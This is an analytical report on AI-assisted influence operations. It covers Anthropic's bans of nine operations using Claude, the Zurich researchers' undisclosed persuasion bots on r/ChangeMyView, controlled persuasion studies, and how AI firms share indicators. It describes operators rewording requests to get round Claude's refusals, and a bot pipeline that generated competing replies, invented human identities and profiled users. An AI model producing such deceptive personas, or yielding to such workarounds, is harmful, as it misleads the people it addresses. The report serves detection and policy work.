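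| Who ran it | What they used Claude for | How Anthropic found it | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic, linked to the former Wagner mercenary network | Radio scripts, staff contracts and forged government documents | Tip from investigators of the Wagner network | 4 |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Its own investigations in the region | 2 |
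| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul | A platform for targeting Malaysian voters and running about 1,000 fake X accounts | Internal detection | 2 |
| Four people supplying Russian state media | Articles, captions and voiceover scripts | Internal detection | Not given |
| People working for or with three Iranian propaganda institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, personas and posts | Internal investigation | 3 |
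| One person in Bangladesh who supported the Awami League, a party ousted in 2024 | Invented news for videos aimed at rural viewers | Internal investigation | 3 |
| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonating an activist and profiling people in Iran | Internal investigation | 2 |
| One person in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets, many praising a government minister | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
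| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Managing about 300 fake influencer accounts and writing testimony for the UN | Internal investigation | 3 |

These operators used Claude for much more than writing posts. The operator in the Central African Republic had it score radio employees' articles for political loyalty and recommend whom to dismiss. The Turkish company used it to build software that grouped Malaysian voters by constituency, based on census data and millions of voter records, and exploited tensions over race, religion and royalty.

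The case linked to the MEK is the most disturbing. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then used it to hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know the account was AI-assisted. They also collected profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories. The operation is only in Category Two on the Breakout Scale because its material did not spread beyond the group's own channels, but the scale was not designed to measure the danger to someone in Iran who confides in an impostor.

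Many of the operators were easy to recognise once somebody looked. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, but his software, in a file called "fake_news_3.py", always requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. The French agency's supposedly independent news sites shared the same hosting and once published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. The Iranians hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers but named their employers in their conversations with Claude. More careful operators would have been harder to find, so the nine cases may overrepresent careless operations.

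They also show how similar propaganda and marketing can be. The Kenyan operator used the same template to promote shops as to praise the energy minister, and even presented the advertisements as spontaneous tweets. A classifier trained on this case might flag many marketing firms. Some of them may be just as deceptive, but banning them would do little to protect politics.

Claude's refusals mostly changed the details of the operations without stopping them. Claude would not name real people as militants in the Central African Republic, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. It refused some requests for the Malaysian platform, including material it had identified as political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform. One of the people working for Russian state media told Claude to drop its warnings that claims were unverified.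 In each case, the provider needed to notice that the user kept coming back with the same aim.

The nine operations supported governments, opposition groups and paying clients with no fixed ideology, which is some evidence that Anthropic enforces its rules against more than one political side. None originated in the United States, according to the report's list of regions. But Anthropic selected the cases because they were notable or new, and doesn't say how many others it found, so readers can't tell whether it scrutinizes everyone equally.

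### Did Anthropic see the operations while people were building them?

Social media companies usually discover an operation after it has started posting. Anthropic argues that it may see one earlier, while the operators are still planning the campaign and choosing targets, and can often stop it before it starts. Nobody would then have to find and remove its posts.

The nine cases support this claim only in part. Anthropic says it disrupted the French agency's network early, before the network had built a real audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Its sites were coordinating their posts by 11 September 2025, almost three months before the period when Anthropic carried out the bans in its report. The Bangladeshi operator had generated at least 1,500 headlines, and matching videos had appeared on several platforms. Russian state outlets had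 already published or broadcast some of the material Claude helped write.

The same report's section on surveillance has a better example. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T, a commercial intelligence company. Its user had been building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and had also prepared more than 255 fake identities. Anthropic found the work at the pilot stage and did not think anyone had used the identities yet, so it seems to have acted before the public encountered the fake accounts.

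Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations through its own work, which suggests that monitoring can find operations without outside help. But it began reviewing the operation with the highest rating only after the investigative groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner tipped it off. The operator, in the Central African Republic, was supplying a radio station that broadcast every day.

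## Undisclosed chatbots in a Reddit debate forum

Anthropic did not report whether the bot network it banned had changed anyone's mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure whether their own bots could change people's minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, they had AI models argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum with almost four million users, without telling them that AI wrote the replies. The researchers were not promoting a political cause, but they hid their identities and used fake accounts, as an influence operation would.

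### How the bots argued

Members of the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a comment makes them reconsider, they award it a "delta", so the forum keeps a public record of which arguments worked.

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how the researchers produced the comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. Software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three methods: generic, personalised or community-aligned. For the generic and personalised replies, the researchers used a combination of two hosted models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For the community-aligned replies, they used a version of GPT-4o further trained on comments that had already won deltas.

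With each method, the models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. A semi-automated account posted the winning reply after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours.

The researchers eventually disclosed 34 accounts, which according to The Decoder had made 1,783 comments. Many of the comments included an invented life story, which readers had to take on trust because, unlike a statistic, it could not be looked up. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that described being a male survivor of statutory rape, one that criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

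To personalise a reply, a model read the last 100 posts and comments of the person it was answering and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the instructions for this step, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had consented, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported, and the model had no way to check this.

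### The claimed success rate

| Method | What the models had to work with | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and the writer's guessed traits | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, plus training on earlier winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments, for comparison | | 3% | 2–3% |

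The draft also reports that bots giving personalised replies did better than 99% of regular commenters and 98% of experts who had already won many deltas.

These figures are striking, but the personalised replies did only one percentage point better than the generic ones, which could easily be chance. Secretly profiling people was among the most objectionable things the researchers did, and they have almost no evidence that it helped. Training a model on the forum's own winning comments apparently made it perform worse.

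The comparison with humans is also less reliable than it appears. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478, and the deleted posts may have differed from the rest. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, objected that the study did not control for trolls or other bots, so some of the users who appeared to change their minds may have been bots. A delta also takes little effort to award and doesn't show that the change of opinion lasted. The bots were probably better than most commenters at winning deltas, but the figures don't establish that they were six times as persuasive as people.

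### Who noticed

According to the draft, no forum member ever suggested that AI had written the comments. The researchers took this as a hint that networks of AI bots could blend into online communities.

A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). According to Alpert and Adams, Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts. The draft paper doesn't mention any removals, which is a serious omission given its warning about how hard such accounts are to detect.

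Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, nevertheless said the company had not known about the experiment. Both statements can be true, because Reddit could recognise fake accounts without knowing that one research team ran them all. Reddit didn't say in its statements what gave the accounts away or how much they had posted by then. Its detection weakened the operation but didn't stop it, since 13 accounts were still active when the experiment ended.

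The forum's volunteer moderators found out about the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them, and told members on 26 April. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have noticed the experiment, although their models wrote many of the comments.

### The dispute and the decision not to publish

In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) objected that the forum bans undisclosed AI and that its members had not agreed to be experimented on. The moderators also said that the university's ethics committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion without deceiving anyone, by using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts.

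The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study. They said that the forum's members had asked for arguments against their views, that a person had checked every comment, and that the subject was important. They also argued that the experiment would be realistic only if people didn't know about the bots, because real manipulators don't announce themselves.

This last argument has some force, because an offline test can't show how members react to a bot or whether the platform catches it. But the researchers could have tested undisclosed arguments without inventing a rape survivor. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, also worried about damage to the forum. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes her asking whether people would still trust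 that they weren't talking to bots.

The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the lead researcher received a formal warning, but the university still considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

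The researchers dropped their plan to publish only after the public reaction. Reddit banned the remaining accounts and announced formal legal demands. The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) reports that one of the researchers wrote of receiving dozens of death threats. The team apologised again, stopped using the data and said it would not publish. The university said the decision not to publish was the researchers' own. No journal reviewed the figures in the draft.

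### Controlled experiments on persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues provide much stronger evidence in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

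The study provides the clearest measure of how much more persuasive conversation is than mass-produced posts. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 3 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

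Hackenburg and colleagues then studied why some models were more persuasive than others. Training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%. In their most successful method, a model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The Zurich researchers' tournament was a cruder version of this method.

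Models were also more persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be persuasive. Strategies such as storytelling or appealing to the person's moral values were less effective than facts. Personalisation added only 0.4 points, which is consistent with the tiny difference in the Zurich results.

The more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When told to rely on information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Of these, 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Yet telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The false claims seem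 to be a by-product of making so many claims, so a provider that removed all the false ones might not make its model much less persuasive.

### Why laboratory effects may not carry over

Participants in these experiments are paid to read the replies and report their opinions immediately afterwards, whereas people on social media can ignore a comment, disbelieve it or read others that contradict it.

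The best evidence on this gap is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot for everyday tasks and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. Others used an ordinary version for the same period, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

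The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would shift the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants in the quiet group never saw it mentioned. Even for those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot's remarks were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. Some participants still noticed, and on average the quiet group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

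This experiment simulated a company manipulating its own users, whereas an influence operator posts on somebody else's site. An operator can choose threads where people are already discussing the subject, and everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView has asked for an argument, so the scarcity of openings would matter much less there. But the forum is unusual, and its members are probably easier to persuade than people who haven't asked for a debate. Velez and colleagues also told participants that they were using a chatbot in a study and might see persuasive material, so their result doesn't measure how much an invented human identity would add.

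Passing a model off as human may also make it less persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had models compete with professional canvassers and champion debaters across 18,978 conversations, and the models reliably won. But after coaching, the human experts could match a model limited to human speed and message length. A bot posing as an ordinary forum member has to stay within roughly the same limits, because a comment with 25 claims that appears within seconds will look suspicious.

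*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of these strong effects outside studies. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who applies the laboratory figures directly to elections. The lack of evidence is less reassuring about covert bots, because nobody would be measuring the opinions of the people they persuaded. The Zurich case became public only because the researchers disclosed it.

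### What a provider could have seen

A provider can't recognise this kind of operation from the wording of a reply. Many of the Zurich comments were reasonable arguments about subjects such as housing or dangerous dogs, and no provider would want its model to refuse to write a convincing case for paying teachers more. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A bot that gives good reasons while pretending to be a trauma counsellor is both persuading and manipulating.

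A provider would have had to look at the pattern of requests instead. If every step took one request, each post needed one to filter it, 16 to draft replies and 15 to run the tournament, plus one more for a personalised reply. The 1,061 posts would have taken about 34,000 requests, or roughly 280 a day, divided between at least two providers and an open-weight model. That is too few to stand out by volume, but the routine was distinctive because the same software kept submitting strangers' posts, asking for many competing replies and choosing the most convincing.

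The invented identities were another sign, because one customer was requesting replies that claimed to come from a Black man, a rape survivor and a shelter worker, and those claims couldn't all be true. The profiling requests were probably the easiest to spot, because few ordinary products need to guess a stranger's ethnicity and politics from 100 of their comments. A provider could reasonably refuse or investigate such requests to protect people's privacy, but this probably wouldn't make bots much less persuasive, because personalisation seems to help little.

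As with the wind farm comments, the same pattern could have an innocent explanation. OpenAI's own persuasion test used posts from the same forum and must have involved similar requests. The important difference was that OpenAI showed the replies to recruited testers, while the Zurich researchers posted theirs under false identities.

### A duty to disclose

One possible remedy is to require anyone who runs a chatbot to tell people they are talking to a machine. Members of r/ChangeMyView could then have decided whether to argue with one. A labelled bot also can't credibly claim to have survived a rape, so it loses the advantage of false testimony. Like other rules about behaviour, a disclosure rule is politically neutral.

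Labelling the chatbots as AI probably wouldn't make their arguments less convincing. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a model argued with people about everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants thought the model was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind. People may argue back more about politics, but PsyPost reports an experiment with 955 people in which a chatbot weakened belief in conspiracy theories and other doubtful claims whether or not participants recognised it as AI. Disclosure therefore respects people's right to know who they are dealing with, but it does less to protect their opinions and doesn't tell them who is paying for the bot.

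More obviously, people who run covert operations will ignore the duty to disclose. The forum already had a rule against undisclosed AI, and researchers at a public university knowingly broke it. A legal duty would at least add a penalty, but somebody would still have to find the bots.

Deciding whom the duty should cover is also hard. A duty that applied to every comment AI had helped to write would include people who use a model to correct their English. If it applied only to fully automated accounts, an operator could avoid it by having a person approve each comment before posting, as the Zurich researchers did.

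## One operation found by two companies: sharing information between firms

In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed that April was linked to an actor OpenAI had banned in 2024, in a case it called "A2Z". OpenAI pointed readers to Anthropic's post about the operation, a network of more than a hundred bot accounts run with Claude. The people behind A2Z had lost access to OpenAI's models and later used Anthropic's. Companies share information partly to make such moves harder.

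### From ChatGPT's models to Claude

OpenAI's *Operation "A2Z"* (2024) describes operators who used its API to write biographies for fake personas, analyse other people's posts and draft replies in many languages. The replies appeared on X and Facebook, where OpenAI identified about 150 accounts and suspected there were more. Most often, the replies praised Azerbaijan's government. Others presented the United Arab Emirates as a stable place to invest, supported the National Rally party in France, or argued both for and against Donald Trump. OpenAI thought the operation might be a commercial service because it promoted such a mixture of causes.

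Few people followed the accounts. The most popular one OpenAI found on X had 222 followers, and most had about 20. Real people did sometimes reply, if only to disagree.

OpenAI banned the operators in early June 2024, shortly before the European Parliament elections, and shared information with other companies. The accounts it had identified then went silent throughout the European, British and French elections. OpenAI argued that using AI for so many tasks had made the operators vulnerable, because a single ban interrupted all of those tasks. But some of the accounts started posting again in late August. A few of the new posts looked AI-generated, and OpenAI found that they had not come from its models, so the operators may have replaced OpenAI's models within three months.

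Anthropic published its case on 23 April 2025 but did not give the date of the ban. An editor's note at the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, dates the case to March, which would put the two bans about nine months apart.

OpenAI credited Anthropic's detailed reporting for the connection but did not say which detail revealed it. Both operations ran personas on X and Facebook, promoted the Emirates and discussed Europe's energy supply, apparently for paying clients. Other commercial operations could match that description, so OpenAI may have relied on something more specific, such as an account name. The link is also weak evidence of who paid for either operation, since two clients can hire the same contractor.

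It isn't known whether Anthropic was among the companies OpenAI informed in June 2024. If it was, the warning did not keep the operators off Claude for long; otherwise, the information did not reach one of the companies most likely to need it.

### What an AI company can see

Operators usually need internet access, email addresses and social media accounts before they have much use for a chatbot. Most of the misuse described in OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) came after this stage and before the finished posts appeared online. An email company may therefore notice someone opening a batch of accounts, the AI company sees the drafting, and a social media company can see the posts.

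A provider can see from the drafting that activities which look unrelated from outside are connected. In February 2025 OpenAI reported on an actor who had generated both English comments attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident, and long Spanish articles criticising the United States. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published the articles. On their own, the comments would have looked like the work of Spamouflage, the pro-Chinese network, and readers of the articles had no reason to connect them with the comments.

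In the Burke Institute case, which OpenAI shared with Meta, each company had evidence that the other could not have seen. OpenAI saw the operators tell ChatGPT to hide their Russian origins. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Meta removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts, and found that the operators had spent about $6,400 on advertisements, paid for mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales.

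Social media platforms can find many operations without this help. Meta identified generative AI in every covert network in the same report, but it found the networks through their behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts. One was a commercial operation in Israel with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Its automated accounts used an AI platform's API to mass-produce comments, much as A2Z had done. Meta's description of the case does not name the AI platform. If that platform kept logs, they might show which customer requested the comments and whether that customer was running campaigns on other sites.

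### Indicators and how they can mislead

An indicator is a detail that helps another investigator recognise the same operation. Some indicators identify a specific account, while others only describe how the operators work.

| Indicator | How another company could use it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Domain of a fake news site | Search prompts or posts for the address | Journalists and researchers also discuss the site |
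| Email address or phone number | Look for accounts registered with it | Somebody may have stolen or resold it |
| Network address | Find other accounts that used it | Thousands of people may share one VPN |
| Persona's name or social media account | Look for text written in that name | A real person may have the same name |
| Prompt or instruction file | Search for the same or similar wording | Unconnected users may copy a public template |
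| Description of method | Build a new automated check | A marketing firm may work the same way |

In August 2024, Microsoft published a set of web domains that it attributed to an Iranian operation called Storm-2035. OpenAI used them to find related ChatGPT accounts and discovered that the same people were generating posts for X and Instagram. OpenAI shared its findings with other companies, and Meta confirmed that the Instagram account was linked to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at people in Scotland. Nobody had publicly connected the two campaigns before.

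Matches between accounts can be even more direct. In a hacking case, OpenAI found that somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly used to send fraudulent messages. For the French advertising agency's 70 fake news sites, Anthropic published an identifier from their shared hosting system that tied the sites to one Claude user.

Similar content is much weaker evidence. OpenAI once noticed that an account in one Chinese operation had posted images of the Philippine president that accounts in another operation had already shared. OpenAI judged that this didn't prove a connection, because anyone can copy an image.

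Even a strong technical match may identify a supplier rather than the operator. Meta found that two Russian campaigns had outsourced work to the same contractor. It also removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan, apparently mass-produced for later use. If two customers who didn't know of each other bought accounts from such a stock, those accounts could share phone numbers or network addresses.

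Prompts could be especially useful to other AI companies. Some of the operators in Anthropic's September 2026 report kept their political doctrine in text files, which they reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. An operator who moves to another provider will probably bring such a file, and the new provider could search for it. But a prompt may contain information about the operation's victims, such as the Iranians whom the MEK-linked operators profiled. A company that shared the prompt unedited would spread that information.

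### Private tips and published reports

The simplest way to share information is for one company's investigators to contact another's. This is how Anthropic found the operator who generated batches of 50 tweets about Kenyan politics. OpenAI had noticed activity by someone who had returned to its service after a ban and told Anthropic, which looked for similar activity and found the operator on Claude. This is the kind of sharing one would have hoped for after the A2Z ban.

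AI companies and platforms also share tips with each other. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how the company told OpenAI about a Russian network whose fake accounts had AI-generated profile photos. OpenAI then did its own investigation, found the network among its users and removed it. The two companies have also exchanged leads about scams run from Cambodia.

Outside researchers sometimes have evidence that no company can see. All Eyes on Wagner, one of the groups whose tip led Anthropic to the radio operation in the Central African Republic, obtained invoices for both ChatGPT and Claude. According to the group's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), the invoices belonged to a leading member of Politology, an organisation controlled by Russia's foreign intelligence service. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would normally know that its customer was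 also paying the other.

A private tip helps only the company that receives it. A published report is slower, but it also reaches small companies that have no contacts at OpenAI or Meta. OpenAI recognised A2Z from Anthropic's public reporting. Brandt wants AI companies to publish such reports routinely, as social media companies learned to do over the past decade. Meta also posts indicators in a public repository on the software site GitHub and gives approved researchers access to material from the networks it removes.

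These arrangements depend on goodwill. A company may keep a lead to itself because it is busy, its lawyers are nervous, or the case is embarrassing. The public mostly hears about tips that led to a ban, so these examples don't show how often tips are wrong or ignored.

### The Munich accord and the Frontier Model Forum

Companies have twice made more formal agreements, but neither was designed for a case like A2Z, which posted short comments praising Azerbaijan. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an accord on elections. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, and others joined later. The signatories promised to work together against realistic AI-generated images, audio and video that impersonated candidates or officials or misled people about how to vote.

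The accord was voluntary and covered the 2024 elections. It created no permanent body to pass on leads and no penalty for a company that did nothing. OpenAI found four networks that generated some election content in roughly the first nine months of that year, and none reached a large audience. There is no way to tell whether the accord contributed to this outcome, but it did at least publicly commit rival companies to treating deceptive election content as a shared problem.

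The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a more durable arrangement. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026, its director, Meserole (2026), listed six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists as flaws in models (such as ways of getting round their safeguards), threats, and "capabilities of concern".

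The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* defines threats narrowly, as attempts to gain unauthorised access to AI models or to manipulate them. Its examples of dangerous capabilities concern weapons of mass destruction, hacking and models that act autonomously. An influence operator who pays for an account and asks for 200 polite comments fits none of these categories. The Forum's agreement would cover an unusual trick the operator used to defeat a model's refusals, but apparently not the operator's identity or fake accounts.

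Members can still exchange that information privately, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over Kenya. Extending the agreement to influence operations would give them an established procedure, but six large companies would have to agree on what counts as political deception, which is much more contentious than what counts as a stolen password. The agreement would also leave out developers outside the Forum, such as xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies, so an operator could move to one of those.

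### The loss of American government offices

Several US government offices used to exchange information about foreign influence operations with companies and researchers. Most of them closed or shrank within a year. The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its mandate, and the department closed the smaller office that replaced it in April 2025. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had warned social media companies about foreign fake accounts. That same month, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, put on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. In August 2025, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt used to direct, and move its core work elsewhere.

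Critics of these offices, most of them Republicans, argued that officials had used warnings about foreign propaganda to press companies into suppressing lawful American opinion. Two states took a version of this complaint to the Supreme Court. In 2024 the Court ruled that they and the other plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and it did not decide whether the officials had acted improperly. The concern is reasonable, because a company that depends on a government's goodwill may treat a tip from it as an order. But the offices also had information that companies could not get themselves, such as intelligence agencies' findings about who was paying for a campaign.

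Companies can still share information with the police. In August 2026, Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts linked to Iran, some of which posed as ordinary Americans. In Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had shared information with US law enforcement. Police can investigate crimes, which companies cannot do, but many influence operations break a company's rules without clearly breaking a law.

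### What European law requires

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* distinguishes information sharing, which can go in any direction, from incident reporting, which usually goes from a company to a regulator after something has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act requires incident reporting but does not require companies to warn each other.

The act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. An official code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists harmful manipulation among these risks, meaning the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, for example through deception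 or personalised targeting. OpenAI signed the code a few months after it dropped persuasion from its own Preparedness Framework, so it still has to consider much the same danger in Europe.

These providers must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code sets a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents in the last category, which might include a campaign that invented a polling date and kept thousands of people from voting. A2Z, with 20 followers per account, almost certainly would not qualify. The AI Office is therefore unlikely to hear about most influence operations under this rule. The rule also doesn't require a company that reports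 an operation to tell other providers that the operators might use next.

A lower threshold would produce more reports, but companies would also send files about users' political writing to a public authority, often on uncertain evidence. It would be safer to require each provider to publish regular statistics on the operations it has disrupted, and to leave information about individual users to voluntary tips or legal demands.

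### Privacy and competition law

A user who discusses politics with a chatbot doesn't expect its provider to pass those conversations to a competitor. The GDPR's strict rules on political opinions apply to sharing data as well as monitoring it. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act limits what communications companies may disclose voluntarily and protects message contents more strongly than account records, but how far it covers chatbots is unsettled.

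A company can often avoid sharing much. The name of an invented persona or the address of a fake news site reveals little about any real user, so it makes sense to send these first. In a suspected North Korean hacking case, OpenAI similarly removed identifying details from web addresses that hosted malicious files and submitted the addresses to an online scanning service. Several security companies' products then detected the files.

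Companies can compare email addresses without handing over a readable list by exchanging hashes, which are codes computed from the addresses. If two hashes match, both companies have the same address on file. This protection is limited, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can compute their hashes and look for matches.

Competition law is a further worry. If several large providers agreed to refuse the same customers, a customer they had wrongly excluded could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing only the evidence and deciding separately how to respond. The Forum worked out the limits of its agreement with its members' lawyers, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. More than a year later, Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing, Incident Reporting, Incident Response*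 (2026) was still calling for clearer legal frameworks and protections. Congress included an exemption from antitrust claims in a 2015 law encouraging companies to share technical signs of cyberattacks, but it did not design that law for sharing lists of fake personas, such as those posing as Azerbaijani patriots.

### How one wrong ban becomes many

Suppose a provider shares a list of 1,000 suspected operators with four other providers, and 50 people on the list are innocent and use all five services. If the recipients ban everyone on the list, they add 200 wrongful bans to the original 50, and those 50 people lose access to all five services. If each recipient investigates for itself and clears 80% of the innocent users, there are only 40 more wrongful bans.

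Copied bans can also create false confidence. Suppose the first provider thinks there is a 50% chance that a user is an operator. A second provider then finds separate evidence that is ten times as likely to turn up for an operator as for an innocent person. The probability that the user is an operator rises to about 91%. If the second provider instead copies the first one's ban, the probability should stay at 50%, but an investigator who sees both bans may easily mistake them for two separate pieces of evidence.

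Meta says it investigates every outside lead itself, and OpenAI did the same with the Russian network Meta had told it about. Independent investigation is the most important safeguard, and it works best if the recipient looks for evidence the sender did not have, since two companies that examine the same shared VPN address may both draw the same wrong conclusion. Companies should also tell each other when they reverse a ban. Otherwise, someone who wins an appeal at one provider may remain a suspect at others without knowing it.

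### The comparison with terrorist videos

Social media companies already have a shared database for terrorist material. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced it in 2016 and the following year founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which now runs it. When a member finds a terrorist video, it can add a hash of the file to the database. Other members can then recognise copies, including slightly altered ones, without exchanging the video. Each company decides under its own rules whether to remove what it finds.

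Sharing hashes works for videos because people repost the same ones. An AI model can write a new comment every time, so a database of A2Z's old comments would have caught few of its new ones. Hashes would be more useful for the parts of an operation that stay the same, such as logos, profile pictures and instruction files.

Members of the terrorism database also had a fairly clear idea from the start of whose material belonged in it, because they could refer to the United Nations' list of sanctioned groups. The United States and the EU have sanctioned a few of the companies involved in influence operations, such as Russia's Social Design Agency, but most operators are not on any official list. A provider would have to trust another provider's judgement that a customer was deceiving people.

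Even with clearer definitions, the terrorism database has drawn criticism. Outsiders can't inspect its contents, and human rights groups have warned that automated removal of violent videos destroys evidence of war crimes. A journalist who posts a massacre video to document it may upload the same file as the group that committed the massacre. A shared list of suspected propagandists would have similar problems, and its errors would do more harm because they can exclude a person rather than block a file.

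### Warning the operators

Investigators also have to consider that operators read their reports. An operator who finds a domain on a published list can register another for a few dollars. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that one scam network had asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text, after months of online discussion about them as a sign of AI writing.

Keeping an indicator secret also has a drawback, because other companies can't use it. A sensible order is to tell the affected companies privately, give them time to look for related accounts, and then publish. OpenAI and Meta seem to have done something like this with the Burke Institute. Their reports appeared within two days of each other in August 2026, and Meta had already taken down its part of the campaign.

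Publication also does less damage after a ban, because the operators already know that somebody noticed them. Forcing them to start again can make their work worse. After Meta removed an Iranian network with 294 Instagram accounts, the operators quickly came back, but they gave up their elaborate personas and mostly posted comments from hastily made accounts. Meta concludes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them".

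Some indicators, such as personas, are harder to replace than a domain. An operator who has spent a year building 100 personas loses that work if other companies learn their names. But an operator who learns which habit gave the personas away can correct it and keep the rest. Companies can therefore publish the names and share the detection method only with other investigators. Anthropic published only a sample of the fake news sites in the French agency's network and made the full list of domains and accounts available separately.

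## Three reported operations and what is known of their reach

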